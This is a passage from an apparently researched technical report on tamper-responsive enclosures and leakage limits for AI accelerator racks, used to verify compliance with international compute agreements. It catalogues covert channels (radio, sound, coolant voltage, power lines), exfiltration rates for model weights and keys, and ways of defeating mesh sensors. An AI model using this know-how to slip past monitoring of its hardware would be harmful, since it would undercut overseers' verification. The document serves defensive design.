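A length of bare metal pipe bonded to the wall could ground both. If the metal stays at ground potential, a voltage in the water falls by a factor of about 11 for every pipe radius it travels, so 10 cm of pipe with a 5 cm diameter would in theory weaken it about 15,000-fold. Steel manifolds may already provide much of this, but the rubber hoses don't.

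Sound is harder to stop. Water carries it well, and MIRI found few good measurements of how much data sound could carry along a pipe. The closest figure it cites is 4 Mbit/s, which another team sent through a layer of steel, water and steel. A sealed loop keeps tools away from the cold plates completely, but it still lets sound through. With water on both sides, a steel plate half a millimetre thick transmits about 60% of the sound power at 100 kHz and 1–2% at 1 MHz. The narrow channels of a heat exchanger would weaken the sound further, but a designer could not count on the metal wall alone.

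An owner can also disturb the hardware through the coolant supply, because they control both its temperature and its flow. Colder coolant makes everything on the loop colder by the same amount. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models a rack's temperature as a balance between the heat its chips produce and the heat it loses. In this model, halving the flow doubles the rack's rise above the coolant temperature, as long as little heat escapes to the room.

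An alarm based only on coolant temperature would have to allow a wide range. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* cites 2021 guidelines from ASHRAE, the US association of heating and cooling engineers, that allow water as cold as 2 °C in every class of liquid-cooled equipment, and NVIDIA's newest racks accept water at 45 °C. Flow also varies. In the job-allocation model, six racks share one CDU with a limited total flow, so the load on one rack can change how much coolant another gets.

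The enclosure can make a better check by measuring its electrical power and coolant flow, calculating how much the coolant should warm, and comparing that with the difference between the inlet and outlet temperatures. At 118 kW and 177 litres a minute, the coolant should warm by just under 10 K. A persistent mismatch means a sensor has failed or someone has interfered with one. A slow, consistent chill would still pass this test, so the enclosure also needs a fixed lower limit on coolant temperature.

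A low-temperature limit could be set at about 0 °C without disrupting normal operation. Freezing attacks on memory chips usually require temperatures tens of degrees lower. Coolant containing 25% glycol turns to slush at about −10 °C, so in a sealed loop it would freeze before reaching the temperatures these attacks usually require. If the coolant pipes pass through the enclosure wall, an attacker could replace the coolant with a colder liquid.

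### Power feeds

A processor's current rises and falls with the work it does, so the power cable carries a faint record of the calculation. An attacker who records the current during many encryptions may be able to recover the key, which is why Götte and Scheuermann want filters there. The owner could also send data over the cable on purpose. MIRI cites an experiment by Guri and colleagues in which software sent 1 kbit/s over the power line just by varying a processor's power use. Household power-line modems reach several megabits a second.

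A low-pass filter blocks fast fluctuations but lets the slow mains current through, so a slow channel remains. MIRI notes that the filter has to pass everything up to at least ten times the mains frequency of 50 or 60 Hz to avoid wasting power, and commercial filters of the grade used for classified equipment typically leave a band of several kilohertz open.

Where the designer puts the power shelves affects how hard the filter is to build. Leaving them outside the boundary takes several kilowatts of heat out of the enclosure, but the rack's direct current then has to cross the boundary, and 135 kW at roughly 50 V is about 2,700 A. With the shelves inside, the feed is three-phase mains at perhaps 415 V and less than 200 A in each conductor, for which filters are already on sale. Direct current has no mains frequency to preserve, however, so its filter could in principle block much slower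 fluctuations, though it would need very large coils and capacitors. There appears to be no published analysis of this choice for an accelerator enclosure.

Filters work in both directions, so they also help against voltage disturbances. The attack on start-up checks that Petrie and Aarne describe depends on disturbing the chip's supply at one precise instant. A filter that passes nothing above 10 kHz stretches a sharp pulse from outside to tens of microseconds, which is more than 10,000 clock cycles for a chip running above 1 GHz. The rack's converters and the regulators beside each chip smooth the supply further. Slow dips still get through, so the enclosure needs voltage sensors to switch the chips off before they start making errors.

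The owner can also cut the power, which takes no skill, so the sensors need a battery, as an HSM's do. Petrie and Aarne say the battery could be inside or outside the enclosure. Inside is safer because the owner could disconnect an external battery. An enclosure that relied on one would have to treat its loss as an attack or keep a smaller reserve of its own.

Battery life depends mostly on the type of sensor. A 100 watt-hour laptop battery could run a simple mesh monitor drawing 10 milliwatts for over a year. If the monitor has many channels or a radio and draws 1 watt, the same battery lasts four days, which may not cover shipping and installation.

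The right response to a dying battery depends on the tamper response. An HSM fails safely because a flat battery erases its keys. A design that burns out the chip needs energy to act, so an owner could cut the power, wait for the battery to go flat and then open the box. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to burn out the chip while it still had enough energy. A long power cut would then destroy working accelerators, unless the design instead used a key that the chip cannot run without and that is lost when the battery goes flat.

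Sensors can often detect a weakening battery or a drifting temperature some time before it reaches the alarm level. Götte and Scheuermann propose that the module use that time to copy its secrets to a spare that is already running, then delete its own copy.

### Data cables

The closer the boundary is to the chip, the more data has to cross it. According to Petrie and Aarne, an H100 moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its own memory, 900 gigabytes a second to and from other GPUs over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes a second over PCI Express towards the wider network.

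If each GPU in a 72-GPU rack had its own enclosure and the H100's link speed of 900 gigabytes a second, it would need 72 pairs of wires at 100 Gbit/s per pair. More than 5,000 pairs would then cross the 72 enclosure boundaries. Newer GPUs exchange data faster, but their wires are faster too. A single enclosure around the rack would keep all those wires inside, with perhaps one 800 Gbit/s network link per GPU crossing its boundary.

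Filters do not help on copper data cables, because the legitimate signal occupies the frequencies a filter would have to block. Each copper pair is also a conductive path into the enclosure and can pick up radio signals from nearby electronics. Optical fibre avoids this, because glass does not conduct electricity and a fibre fits through a long, narrow metal tube that stops radio waves.

Designers usually protect data cables from eavesdropping with encryption, which works even if an attacker can touch the cable. Petrie and Aarne propose a component called an interlock, which sits on the only path into and out of the accelerator. It encrypts outgoing data inside the enclosure, and the receiving side detects any change to a message. If the auditable processor also controls how the links agree on their keys, it can identify which accelerators are working together. The interlock could go in the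 network card, which already encrypts traffic and which a third party could replace. Putting it on the faster NVLink connections would be harder, because any delay slows the GPUs' joint calculations.

Encryption doesn't hide the amount and timing of traffic, which may reveal what kind of work a cluster is doing. It also doesn't protect against a valid but malicious request. Götte and Scheuermann point out that a flaw in the software that answers outside requests can expose all of an HSM's secrets without anyone touching the mesh. PCI Express is an obvious route for such requests to an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read a GPU's memory directly, although its confidential computing mode blocks this access. An enclosure with a PCI Express cable through its wall would depend on that mode to prevent such reads.

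In a verification scheme, an owner who controls the hardware can use encrypted traffic to hide undeclared results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed for this case. It would sit where the data centre's traffic is already decrypted and record a hash of it, a short fingerprint that the owner must later be able to match with the original data.

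The gateway also receives and re-emits each message, which removes signals hidden in the light itself, such as an unexpected polarization. It evens out the timing and overwrites the free fields in message headers with random numbers that both parties generate together. If the owner encrypts traffic end to end, Cankaya and colleagues propose that the owner keep the keys for later inspection. The choice of keys could also carry a hidden message, so they suggest generating the keys jointly as well. They assume that no data leaves by any other route, and they don't try to solve the physical monitoring that this requires.

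### A survey of leaks for an owner who must not be caught

MIRI's survey addresses that problem, assuming that an international agreement limits how AI chips may be used and that the verifier monitors the data cables. The owner is a state that may hide equipment inside its servers but wants to stay in the agreement, so it must avoid being caught cheating. MIRI calls this a covert adversary. Unlike an ordinary thief, who needs to succeed only once, a covert adversary loses if it is detected once, so each added layer of detection helps the verifier even if every layer is imperfect.

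The survey groups possible channels by physical medium. Many of the rates it reports come from experiments with purpose-built equipment, often pressed onto clean, flat metal. Such a setup would be hard to arrange secretly inside a server.

| Channel | Rates that MIRI reports | Needs special hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300 kbit/s at point-blank range, 100 kbit/s through 15 cm of concrete | No, ordinary memory chips |
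| Hidden optical fibre | Mbit/s expected, not measured | Yes |
| Sound in air | 800 kbit/s at 0.7 m, 180 kbit/s at 6 m | Yes |
| Sound in solids | 17 Mbit/s through 6 cm of steel, 2 Mbit/s through 5 cm of aluminium | Yes |
| Sound in coolant | 4 Mbit/s across steel and water | Yes |
| Power line | Several Mbit/s with a modem, 1 kbit/s with software alone | Not for the slower rate |
| Voltage in coolant | Hundreds of kbit/s, estimated | Yes |
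| Magnetic fields through shielding | 5 to 100 bit/s | Not for 5 and 40 bit/s |

MIRI thinks the list of fast channels is complete, but admits that this is a strong claim and asks readers to find gaps. It excludes magnetic and thermal channels because they are too slow to matter for its purpose.

A leak of a few kilobits a second is acceptable for that purpose. At 5 kbit/s, copying a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each (560 gigabits) would take about three and a half years. That rate is also too slow to train one model across several sites, because the machines constantly exchange huge files. MIRI calls it borderline useless for secretly running a model across sites, especially if inspectors regularly wipe the servers' memory.

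The three-year figure applies to one channel. MIRI draws its perimeter around a group of racks, and a large site has many such groups. If 100 of them held the same model and each leaked a different part of it at 5 kbit/s, the whole model would be out in 13 days. An owner could also send about 100 English words a second at that rate, enough to carry the answers from a secret model already inside. The tolerance therefore works well against moving a model's weights through one leak, but less well against many leaks or short outputs. MIRI mentions memory wipes partly as a way to keep secret models from staying on the servers.

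To limit the rate, MIRI relies on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most information that any signal can carry through a noisy channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A verifier who can't control the band can still lower the ratio by weakening the signal or adding noise. Engineers measure both changes in decibels, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power.

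If the owner can use a band 1 GHz wide, holding the capacity to 1 kbit/s requires log₂(1 + SNR) = 0.000001, which puts the signal about 62 decibels below the noise. MIRI reports that some enclosures built to the US specification NSA 94-106 weaken radio signals by 100 decibels between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, shows that such a room needs shielding on all six sides, filters on the electricity supply, treated penetrations and a special door. MIRI doubts that a rack enclosure with so much airflow, power and cabling could match that shielding cheaply, so its own design adds noise to compensate.

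### The eight-rack design

MIRI draws its example boundary around eight NVL72 racks, a unit that NVIDIA sells as a building block. A unit this large can serve customers largely on its own. Even at thousands of words or word fragments a second per GPU, its traffic with customers would be only a few gigabits a second, little enough to monitor over a handful of links. At Cankaya and colleagues' figure of about 200 bytes per fragment, 576 GPUs each producing 2,000 fragments a second would send about 1.8 Gbit/s. Training, or splitting the work on each request between units, needs far more traffic across the boundary.

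The walls are sheet metal on at least five sides, with doors for maintenance. One millimetre of steel blocks radio almost perfectly, so any leakage comes through the openings. Air, water and cables pass through conduits with at least two right-angle bends, each of which weakens ultrasound by 15 to 25 decibels. MIRI also relies on honeycomb meshes and jamming against radio.

A jammer inside the enclosure fills the relevant frequencies with noise, and the metal walls keep that noise from disturbing anyone outside. The verifier's receiver can still listen for hidden signals if the jammer pauses briefly at unpredictable times, or if it runs continuously and the receiver has the exact noise pattern to subtract. MIRI cites an experiment with ordinary radios in which such subtraction removed 39 decibels of noise. The owner can't subtract the noise without knowing the pattern. Metal sheets between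 the racks weaken short-range signals between them.

MIRI assumes 64 power cables for the eight racks. Through a filter that passes 10 kHz of bandwidth, each cable could carry 10 kbit/s if the signal were as strong as the noise, and about 67 kbit/s if it were 100 times stronger. Together the cables could carry between 640 kbit/s and 4.3 Mbit/s, far above the target. MIRI expects continuous jamming to cut this to tens of bits per second per cable, or a few kilobits per second in total. That reduction depends on jamming that nobody has yet demonstrated on such cables.

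MIRI's design grounds the coolant pipes and the water in them. To stop sound from travelling along the water, the coolant would fall through air into a transparent tank inside the enclosure, which would also expose any cable hidden in the line. This would be awkward because eight GB300 racks with coolant at 45 °C need about 24 litres a second, and sound can still travel down the stream unless it breaks into drops. The coolant would also lose the pressure that pushes it through the cold plates, so new pumps inside the enclosure would have to restore it, using about 6 kW by Lenovo's figures. The return line would need the same treatment, and contact with air would speed up corrosion. MIRI's enclosure has doors, so staff could service this equipment, but in a sealed enclosure a tank would make the problem of worn-out pumps worse.

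Air gaps between the racks and vibration mounts underneath them interrupt sound travelling through the structure, and the racks are electrically isolated from the enclosure walls. A tempered glass plate under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up through the floor. On the data links, the verifier can convert light into electrical signals and back into light at the boundary, as Cankaya and colleagues propose for the whole site. Alternatively, the verifier can search the light for hidden signals without telling the owner how sensitive the search is.

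Inspections have to catch what the hardware misses. If a fraction p of devices contains hidden equipment and inspectors check n devices at random, they have a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding at least one. Checking 300 devices gives a 95% chance of detecting cheating if 1% of devices contain hidden equipment, provided that each check is reliable. Taking hardware apart is more reliable than looking at it, but destroying ten racks would give only a 65% chance of detecting cheating if one rack in ten contained hidden equipment, and about a 10% chance if one in a hundred did. MIRI is unsure whether teardowns favour the inspector, and trusts that intelligence services would know what to look for.

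The survey is based on three weeks of research, and nobody has built the design, including the parts that MIRI expects to cost under 1% as much as the monitored hardware. MIRI recommends building a prototype and using an independent team of attackers. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, who also wrote the survey, lists power filters and quickly manufactured enclosures as open problems. Companies make today's high-grade filters in small numbers, largely by hand. If time were short, MIRI would start with radio from ordinary components and signals on the power lines, the channels that need no hidden hardware.

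### When a few hundred bits are enough

Limiting leakage to a few kilobits a second does not protect a cryptographic key. At 5 kbit/s, a 256-bit key would leak in about 0.05 seconds. Even the magnetic channels that MIRI ignores could leak it in 51 seconds at 5 bit/s, or about 6 seconds at 40 bit/s, through shielding that stops almost everything else.

This also weakens the three-year figure for model weights. Operators often store encrypted weights outside the accelerators, where an insider may be able to copy them at full speed and then need only the small decryption key. The signing key in Petrie and Aarne's scheme is just as small.

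Not every channel in MIRI's table threatens a key. The high rates require a sender inside the enclosure, and the owner's software normally cannot read a key held in a separate security processor. Unless someone planted a backdoor in that processor, the attacker has to rely on accidental leaks, which are far slower, although the attacker can record the same operation millions of times.

In the worst case given by the Shannon–Hartley formula, keeping the total leak below 256 bits for a key that stays the same for five years means leaking less than about 0.0000016 bit/s. In a band 1 GHz wide, the signal would have to be about 150 decibels below the noise, far beyond the 100 decibels that good enclosures achieve and the 62 that MIRI's tolerance requires. Replacing the key every day relaxes the requirement to about 117 decibels. These figures assume an ideal attacker who learns as much as the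 channel can carry. Accidental leaks use very little of that capacity, so a real design can probably manage with less suppression.

Shielding, grounding and power filters still help under the stricter goal, but they have to work much better. They also have to sit inside the protected boundary, since a thief who isn't afraid of detection will remove anything outside it. Encryption on the data cables needs no change. Added noise gives limited protection because an attacker can average it out over many recordings. For a typical recording attack, 20 decibels more noise means the attacker needs roughly 100 times as many recordings, so the noise protects a key only if the key changes before the attacker has collected enough. A jammer would also interfere with any radio sensor used to detect tampering inside the enclosure.

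Random inspections lose most of their value against key theft, because finding the hidden equipment a month later does not undo the theft, and the operator can only replace the key. The chip itself has to protect its secrets, for example by changing keys often and processing them in a small shielded area far from the walls and cables.

MIRI's wider verification scheme faces the same strict limit on leaks from the owner to the verifier, because the verifier's devices would process the owner's secrets inside the owner's data centre. Cankaya accepts practically no leakage and counts even the single bit that a dishonest device could send by failing on purpose. The two sides would have to agree in advance how many such failures to allow.

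## Covering a server or rack with sensors

Pipes, power feeds and data cables take up only a small part of an enclosure's surface, and sensors have to cover the rest. A typical rack, 0.6 m wide, 1.2 m deep and 2.2 m high, has a surface of about 9.4 square metres. Premise 6, that a sensing surface this large is imprecise and prone to false triggers, is true of one long mesh loop wrapped around the whole rack. If the designer instead divides the mesh into about 940 zones and measures each one separately, every zone is as sensitive as a small mesh, and random noise becomes manageable. The hard part is keeping thousands of joints and circuits working for years, because a failed joint gives the same reading as a cut.

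### How a circuit reads a mesh

The simplest monitor passes a small current through the trace and measures its resistance. If a drill cuts the trace, the current stops, and the circuit can detect this however long the trace is. A more skilled attacker can scrape the coating off two points on the trace, solder a wire between them, and then remove the bypassed section. Current keeps flowing, and the resistance drops slightly because the path is shorter.

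Some monitors measure capacitance, the amount of charge that neighbouring traces store at a given voltage. It depends on the traces' area and spacing and on the material between them, so it changes when a tool removes copper or comes close. A third method, time-domain reflectometry, sends a short electrical pulse into the trace and records the echoes. Every irregularity reflects part of the pulse, and the echo's delay depends on how far along the trace the irregularity is. Embedded System Lab's *Experiment* describes using the same method to locate faults in cables.

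The smallest drill the mesh must catch determines how fine its traces have to be. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues explain in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* that if traces and gaps are equally wide, a drill is certain to sever a trace only if it is at least three times as wide as the trace. If a second layer of traces covers the gaps, twice the width is enough, so traces 0.15 mm wide catch a 0.3 mm drill. The IBM cryptographic card they examined has traces at most 0.3 mm apart on its most sensitive layer. A competing HP module has traces and gaps 1 mm wide and still earned a FIPS 140-2 Level 4 certificate.

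A coarse mesh might also be enough for a rack. Immler and colleagues note that certifiers do not count a hole by itself as an attack, and that opening a chip's package would probably take a hole 3 to 6 mm wide. But a verification scheme also has to stop the owner from inserting a thin probe or an optical fibre, and a single layer of 1 mm traces could miss a drill almost 3 mm wide.

### Why a larger mesh is less sensitive

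In the example from Götte and Scheuermann used earlier, bridging a 5 mm square in a mesh 10 cm on a side changes the resistance by about 0.25%. That figure is the ratio of the two areas, because at a fixed spacing the length of the trace is proportional to the area it covers:

ΔR / R = a / A

Here a is the area the attacker bridges and A is the area of the whole mesh. The table extends the example to larger boundaries, each covered by a single loop.

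| Boundary | Surface | Change from bridging 5 × 5 mm | Zones of 10 × 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example mesh | 0.01 m² | 0.25% | 1 |
| One compute tray (44 × 77 × 4.4 cm) | 0.8 m² | 32 parts per million | 78 |
| DGX H100 server | 1.8 m² | 14 parts per million | 180 |
| Whole rack | 9.4 m² | 3 parts per million | 940 |

With traces and gaps 0.15 mm wide, the rack's loop would be about 31 km long. Laboratory instruments can resolve a resistance change of three parts per million, but copper's resistance changes that much when it warms by 0.0007 K. A capacitance measurement loses sensitivity in the same proportion, because the capacitance of the whole mesh also grows with its area.

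Dividing the mesh into zones of 100 square centimetres brings the signal back to 0.25% in whichever zone the attacker targets. Zoning does not help against an attacker who solders in a jumper with the same resistance as the section it replaces, about 0.27 ohms in this example. The reading would dip by 0.12% while both paths were connected and return to normal after the cut. Pulse and capacitance measurements are better at detecting this, because the jumper has a different shape from the trace it replaces.

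One tray needs fewer zones than a rack, but covering all 18 compute trays separately would take about 1,400, about 50% more than covering the rack, and would leave the switch trays without sensors. However, a false trigger in one tray would disable only four GPUs.

### Wiring 940 zones

Each zone's trace has two ends, so connecting every zone to one central monitor would take about 1,900 wires. A designer would more likely put small monitoring circuits on each panel. Thales' *Mesh Sensor* is one such circuit design, meant to be built into a larger chip. It measures 16 inputs in turn, raises an alarm when a reading is too high or too low, and detects a change in less than 100 microseconds. About 60 of them could cover the rack. Each typically draws less than 4 microamperes, so together they would draw about a quarter of a milliampere. The current through the mesh may add to that, but a small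 battery could probably still supply it.

Touchscreens reduce the wiring further by arranging their electrodes in rows and columns and measuring the capacitance at each crossing. A side wall of the rack would need 12 columns and 22 rows to form 264 zones, and all six faces together would need about 160 lines. However, a 1 mm probe is much smaller than a finger and so harder to detect, and long lines add stray capacitance that hides small changes. The circuit would also have to check each line for breaks.

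Ordinary circuit-board factories work with panels of roughly 45 by 60 cm, so the walls would consist of about 35 boards. Neighbouring boards would have to overlap, since a needle could otherwise go through the joint between them. The walls would also have to overlap along the rack's outer edges, which total about 16 m. An overlap of 2 cm would add only about 3% to the mesh area, so the difficulty is in assembling the boards accurately.

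Doors make the edges harder to protect. A door needs sensors that detect when it opens and a flexible cable across its hinge, and the cable wears with use. In the HP module, two covers press firmly on the circuit board, and prying them apart releases the pressure and opens several electrical contacts. A rack door could work the same way, but a door 2.2 m high flexes and expands with heat, so the contacts would need enough spring travel to stay closed. Bolting the panels shut permanently would avoid the problem but rule out repairs.

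### Reading a mesh with pulses

*High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2026) describes a pulse-based monitor built from standard parts that cost less than €10. According to Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry*, a microcontroller times the pulses and samples the echoes, while an amplifier chip meant for HDMI video signals sharpens each pulse. The pulse rises in less than 200 picoseconds, and the circuit can separate echoes about 200 picoseconds apart. A signal travels roughly 3 cm through a circuit board in that time. Because the echo travels out and back, the monitor can locate a disturbance to within about 1.5 cm of trace.

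The echoes from an intact mesh form a fingerprint. Software compares new measurements with this fingerprint and wipes the data if enough of them differ significantly. In the tests, the system detected every attack, including touching the trace with an oscilloscope probe and soldering onto it under magnification. Hackaday reports that the circuit could also detect temperature changes and distinguish copies of the same mesh, which would make it hard for an attacker to substitute an identical board. Hackaday also reports that getting past the system would take great skill and custom tools, such as a nonconductive drill bit.

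The results come from a small number of specimens. The design files for *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring* mention about 120. Even if the software had caught an attack on every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5% at 95% confidence. Testing for false triggers would take far longer, because a rack's sensors would take thousands of readings a second for years.

Götte and Scheuermann claim a 25-fold improvement in resolution over earlier work. A commenter on Hackaday's article, who says the paper cites his own design, disputes this and claims his was already faster five years ago. Either way, a €10 monitor on ordinary circuit boards makes it cheaper to put one in every zone. Parts for 940 zones would cost at most about €9,400, and less if each monitor switched between several traces.

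However, the gigahertz part of a pulse loses very roughly a third of its strength per metre of trace in ordinary circuit-board material. A zone with 0.15 mm traces contains 33 m of trace, so no sharp echo would return from its far end. With traces and gaps 1 mm wide, the same zone would have only 5 m of trace, and about 1% of the signal would survive the round trip. A rack-sized mesh that uses pulses would therefore need either coarse traces or several short ones per zone.

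Reflectometry could also monitor the cables that link the panels. Tedeschi, Smith and colleagues (2015), at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, studied it as a way to detect tampering with the data lines of unattended nuclear-safeguards instruments.

### A mesh that also produces a key

Immler and colleagues designed a cover that measures capacitance and needs no battery. It is 14 cm on a side and made of ordinary flexible circuit board, whereas their earlier envelope needed a custom manufacturing process. Like the battery-free enclosures described earlier, the cover yields its key at power-up, but a circuit underneath first checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits. The circuit keeps monitoring the cover while the system runs.

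No two measurements are exactly alike, so the key needs error correction. At the factory, the circuit derives the key once, stores helper data that does not reveal it, and discards the key. In the field, it combines the helper data with a new measurement to recover the same key. The correction must be strong enough that a warm day does not make the key unrecoverable, but not so strong that it also corrects the damage from a small hole and lets the damaged mesh produce the right key.

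Immler and colleagues made 115 covers and tested them with physical attacks and environmental changes. They aim for security comparable to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, and their attacker model includes only holes at least 0.3 mm wide. Götte and Scheuermann consider the approach very secure in principle, but say that it limits board area and component height and needs expensive analog electronics.

The height limit would matter less on a rack, because its walls are flat, but the area limit would matter more, because tiling 9.4 square metres would take about 480 such covers. If the enclosure needed a correct key from every cover, one faulty cover would stop the whole rack from starting. The cover seems better suited to the small processor that would check an accelerator's workload, because that processor fits on a flat board and gives off little heat. The cover would still have to leave a route for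 the accelerator's signals.

### Sensing the whole volume

Radio sensing, described earlier as a way to guard air vents, monitors the whole enclosure and so needs no zones. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) tests this on a computer case, with an attacker who inserts a metal needle. The paper argues that a system able to detect a needle 0.3 mm thick would also detect larger objects or an open lid. It also warns that radio waves may cover some regions poorly in an interior with a complicated shape. This applies to a rack, because a radio in the space between its metal trays and the walls would sense little of what happened inside a tray.

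Halfacree reports in *This Computer System Protects Itself Against Physical Intrusion* that cheap radio hardware also works, but detects tampering less well. Changes in temperature and humidity could still cause false detections, which researcher Johannes Tobisch hoped to address with machine learning. The switchable reflecting panel in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* also reduces the bandwidth the system needs from several gigahertz to as little as 20 MHz, which makes it easier to comply with radio regulations.

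A reader of Hackaday's article proposes filling the enclosure with nitrogen at 30 pounds per square inch and triggering the tamper response if the pressure drops. If that means roughly one atmosphere above the surrounding air, each side wall of a rack would have to withstand a force of about 27 tonnes. The idea suits smaller volumes better, such as cable conduits. Götte and Scheuermann mention a 1988 patent for protecting a communication cable by running it through a conduit of pressurized gas, and the same method could protect a rack's data cables.

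### What causes false triggers

Temperature is the largest disturbance for a copper mesh. A 30 K swing, roughly the difference between cool supply water and the coolant leaving a busy rack, changes copper's resistance by about 12%, nearly 50 times the signal from the 5 mm bridge. Commercial devices avoid such swings by limiting the temperatures at which they operate. Immler and colleagues note that the IBM card works only between 10 and 35 °C, while the coolant leaves a modern rack at about 55 °C.

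Unlike an HSM, a liquid-cooled rack does not lose its heat through the mesh, so a designer can insulate its walls. With 3 cm of ordinary foam between the equipment and the mesh, a 25 K swing inside the rack would warm the mesh by only 2 or 3 K. The effect of that warming would still be larger than the signal from a bridge, so the circuit would also need thermometers or a way to compare neighbouring zones.

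Using a different metal would help more. The resistance of manganin, an alloy used in precision resistors, changes by roughly 0.002% per kelvin, so a 30 K swing would shift the reading by only 0.06%. Manganin therefore suits a monitor that measures resistance. But it has about 25 times the resistivity of copper, so pulses would fade much faster in it, and copper is better for a monitor that uses pulses.

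The speed at which a reading changes also helps distinguish heat from an attack. A training job can raise a rack's power within seconds, but the walls take minutes to warm, whereas a soldered bridge changes the reading at once. The circuit can therefore adjust to slow drift and respond only to sudden changes. An attacker might exploit that by making each change gradually, so the circuit also needs a fixed limit on the total drift it will accept.

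Some designers use this sensitivity to heat on purpose. *Security system for detecting tampering and thermal side channel attacks* describes a three-layer mesh that a circuit probes with radio pulses to detect temperature changes, breaks and short circuits. In a rack, such a mesh would raise an alarm whenever the workload changed, unless the software accounted for the expected temperature.

Fans and pumps shake the walls, and worn bearings make the shaking worse. Vibration usually stretches the panels by very little, perhaps a few thousandths of a percent, and a trace's resistance rises by about twice the percentage it stretches. Wear is more serious, because vibration rubs connector contacts together until their resistance becomes unsteady, and it can eventually crack a trace. A bridge in a zone of fine copper traces changes the resistance by only about 0.27 ohms, so one bad contact could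 easily cause a similar change.

Immler and colleagues explain that a battery-backed HSM is armed at the factory and must survive shipping with its sensors running, often through more heat and vibration than it will meet in use. Manufacturers therefore usually send such devices by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs, which would be awkward for a two-tonne rack. The owner could arm the enclosure after delivery, but then someone trusted would have to check that no one had opened it in transit. A mesh that derives its own key could detect at power-up whether it had been opened.

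### How many false triggers a rack can tolerate

If a designer accepts one false trigger per rack per century, a site with 1,000 racks would still have ten a year. With 940 zones per rack, that limit allows each zone one false trigger every 94,000 years. If the circuit reads each zone ten times a second, at most one reading in about 30 trillion can be false.

The table shows what this requires if each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05% and the attacker makes the usual 5 mm bridge, which changes the reading by 0.25%.

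| Alarm threshold | Average time between false triggers in one rack | Chance that a single reading catches the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.04 seconds | 98% |
| 0.25% | 3 minutes | 50% |
| 0.30% | 15 hours | 16% |
| 0.35% | 16 months | 2% |
| 0.38% | About 110 years | 0.5% |

No threshold in the table both avoids false triggers and reliably detects a bridge. A low one triggers constantly, and a high one misses almost every reading of a real bridge. But the bridge stays in place, so the circuit can average several readings before it decides. Averaging four halves the random error, and a threshold of about 0.19% then gives roughly one false trigger a century while catching more than 99% of bridges within half a second. The delay matters little because the attacker still has to cut the bypassed section and insert a tool after placing the bridge.

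Averaging would not work for a single loop around the rack. With the same relative error, detecting its change of three parts per million as reliably would take about 3.5 million readings, or four days at ten a second, and the temperature of the walls would change by far more than 0.0007 K in that time.

Averaging removes random errors but does not correct for drift or broken parts, which probably set the limit. One false trigger per century allows about 1,140 failures per billion hours of operation for the whole rack, or 1.2 per zone. A small integrated circuit typically fails a few to a few tens of times per billion hours. Sixty monitoring circuits at ten failures each would use up about half of the rack's allowance, before counting connectors, solder joints or batteries.

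A second mesh layer with its own circuits would greatly relax this limit if the enclosure triggered only when both layers showed a fault in the same zone. Suppose each layer fails in a given zone once in 1,000 years, about 100 times as often as the single-layer limit allows. Over five years, the chance that both layers fail in that zone is 0.005 × 0.005, or 1 in 40,000. Across 940 zones, the chance of a false trigger over that period is about 2% per rack, or roughly one every 200 years.

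The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. A cooling failure or a leak could disturb both at once, and an attacker might heat the whole room to hide a small change in one zone. If hundreds of zones were disturbed, the enclosure could stop the GPUs and lock them until an inspector arrives, reserving the harsher response for a clear break in a single area. The second layer also gives a patient attacker a new opportunity, because after a fault in one layer, only one mesh protects that zone. The enclosure would therefore have to report the fault and let the remaining layer trigger alone, which would return that zone's risk of a false trigger to that of a single mesh until someone repaired the fault.

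## Enclosures proposed or built for AI hardware

The closest product on sale to a sealed AI server is a small computer in a tamper-responsive box, made by the New York company Private Machines. Its processor probably draws 100 W at most, and the box's top-level security certificate applies only while the computer is off. For accelerators, there are detailed proposals and a start-up's claims. Two plans from 2026 put most of the protection in the building rather than the enclosure.

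### A certified box with its computer switched off

NIST, the US agency that runs the FIPS 140 scheme, certified the ENFORCER R1 at Level 4 in May 2021 (*Certificate #3932*, 2021). In its *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (2021), the public document behind the certificate, Private Machines describes one metal box inside another, with a tamper-sensitive membrane surrounding the inner one. A secure microcontroller holds the keys and constantly sends a random signal across the membrane. It immediately erases the keys if the signal comes back wrong or if its temperature or voltage sensors detect an attack.

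A random signal is harder to fake than a steady one because an attacker can't record it and play it back. The company describes a method that detects breaks in the membrane, but it is unclear whether the circuit would also detect a wire soldered around a section of trace, since the wire could carry the same signal.

The inner box can hold one ordinary server board with up to four memory modules and five solid-state drives. The boards' model numbers match compact Supermicro boards about 17 cm square, whose processors are rated at roughly 100 W or less. A full box might therefore draw 150 W, about a tenth of what one GB300 GPU draws. This is an estimate, since Private Machines gives no wattage in its hardware description.

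The certificate does not cover that computer, which Private Machines excludes from the FIPS requirements and keeps off for as long as the certificate applies. Switching it on sets an irreversible marker and erases nearly all the keys. The microcontroller's services still work afterwards, so the box probably still protects whatever runs inside, but it is no longer certified.

The ENFORCER SRX1 is a larger unit that holds several R1 blades, according to a product directory entry, CyberSecTools' *Private Machines ENFORCER*. The Level 4 certificate therefore applies to each blade with its computer off and does not cover a working SRX1. HashiCorp's partner page, *Private Machines*, nonetheless promotes the SRX1 as the world's first cloud-ready server certified at Level 4.

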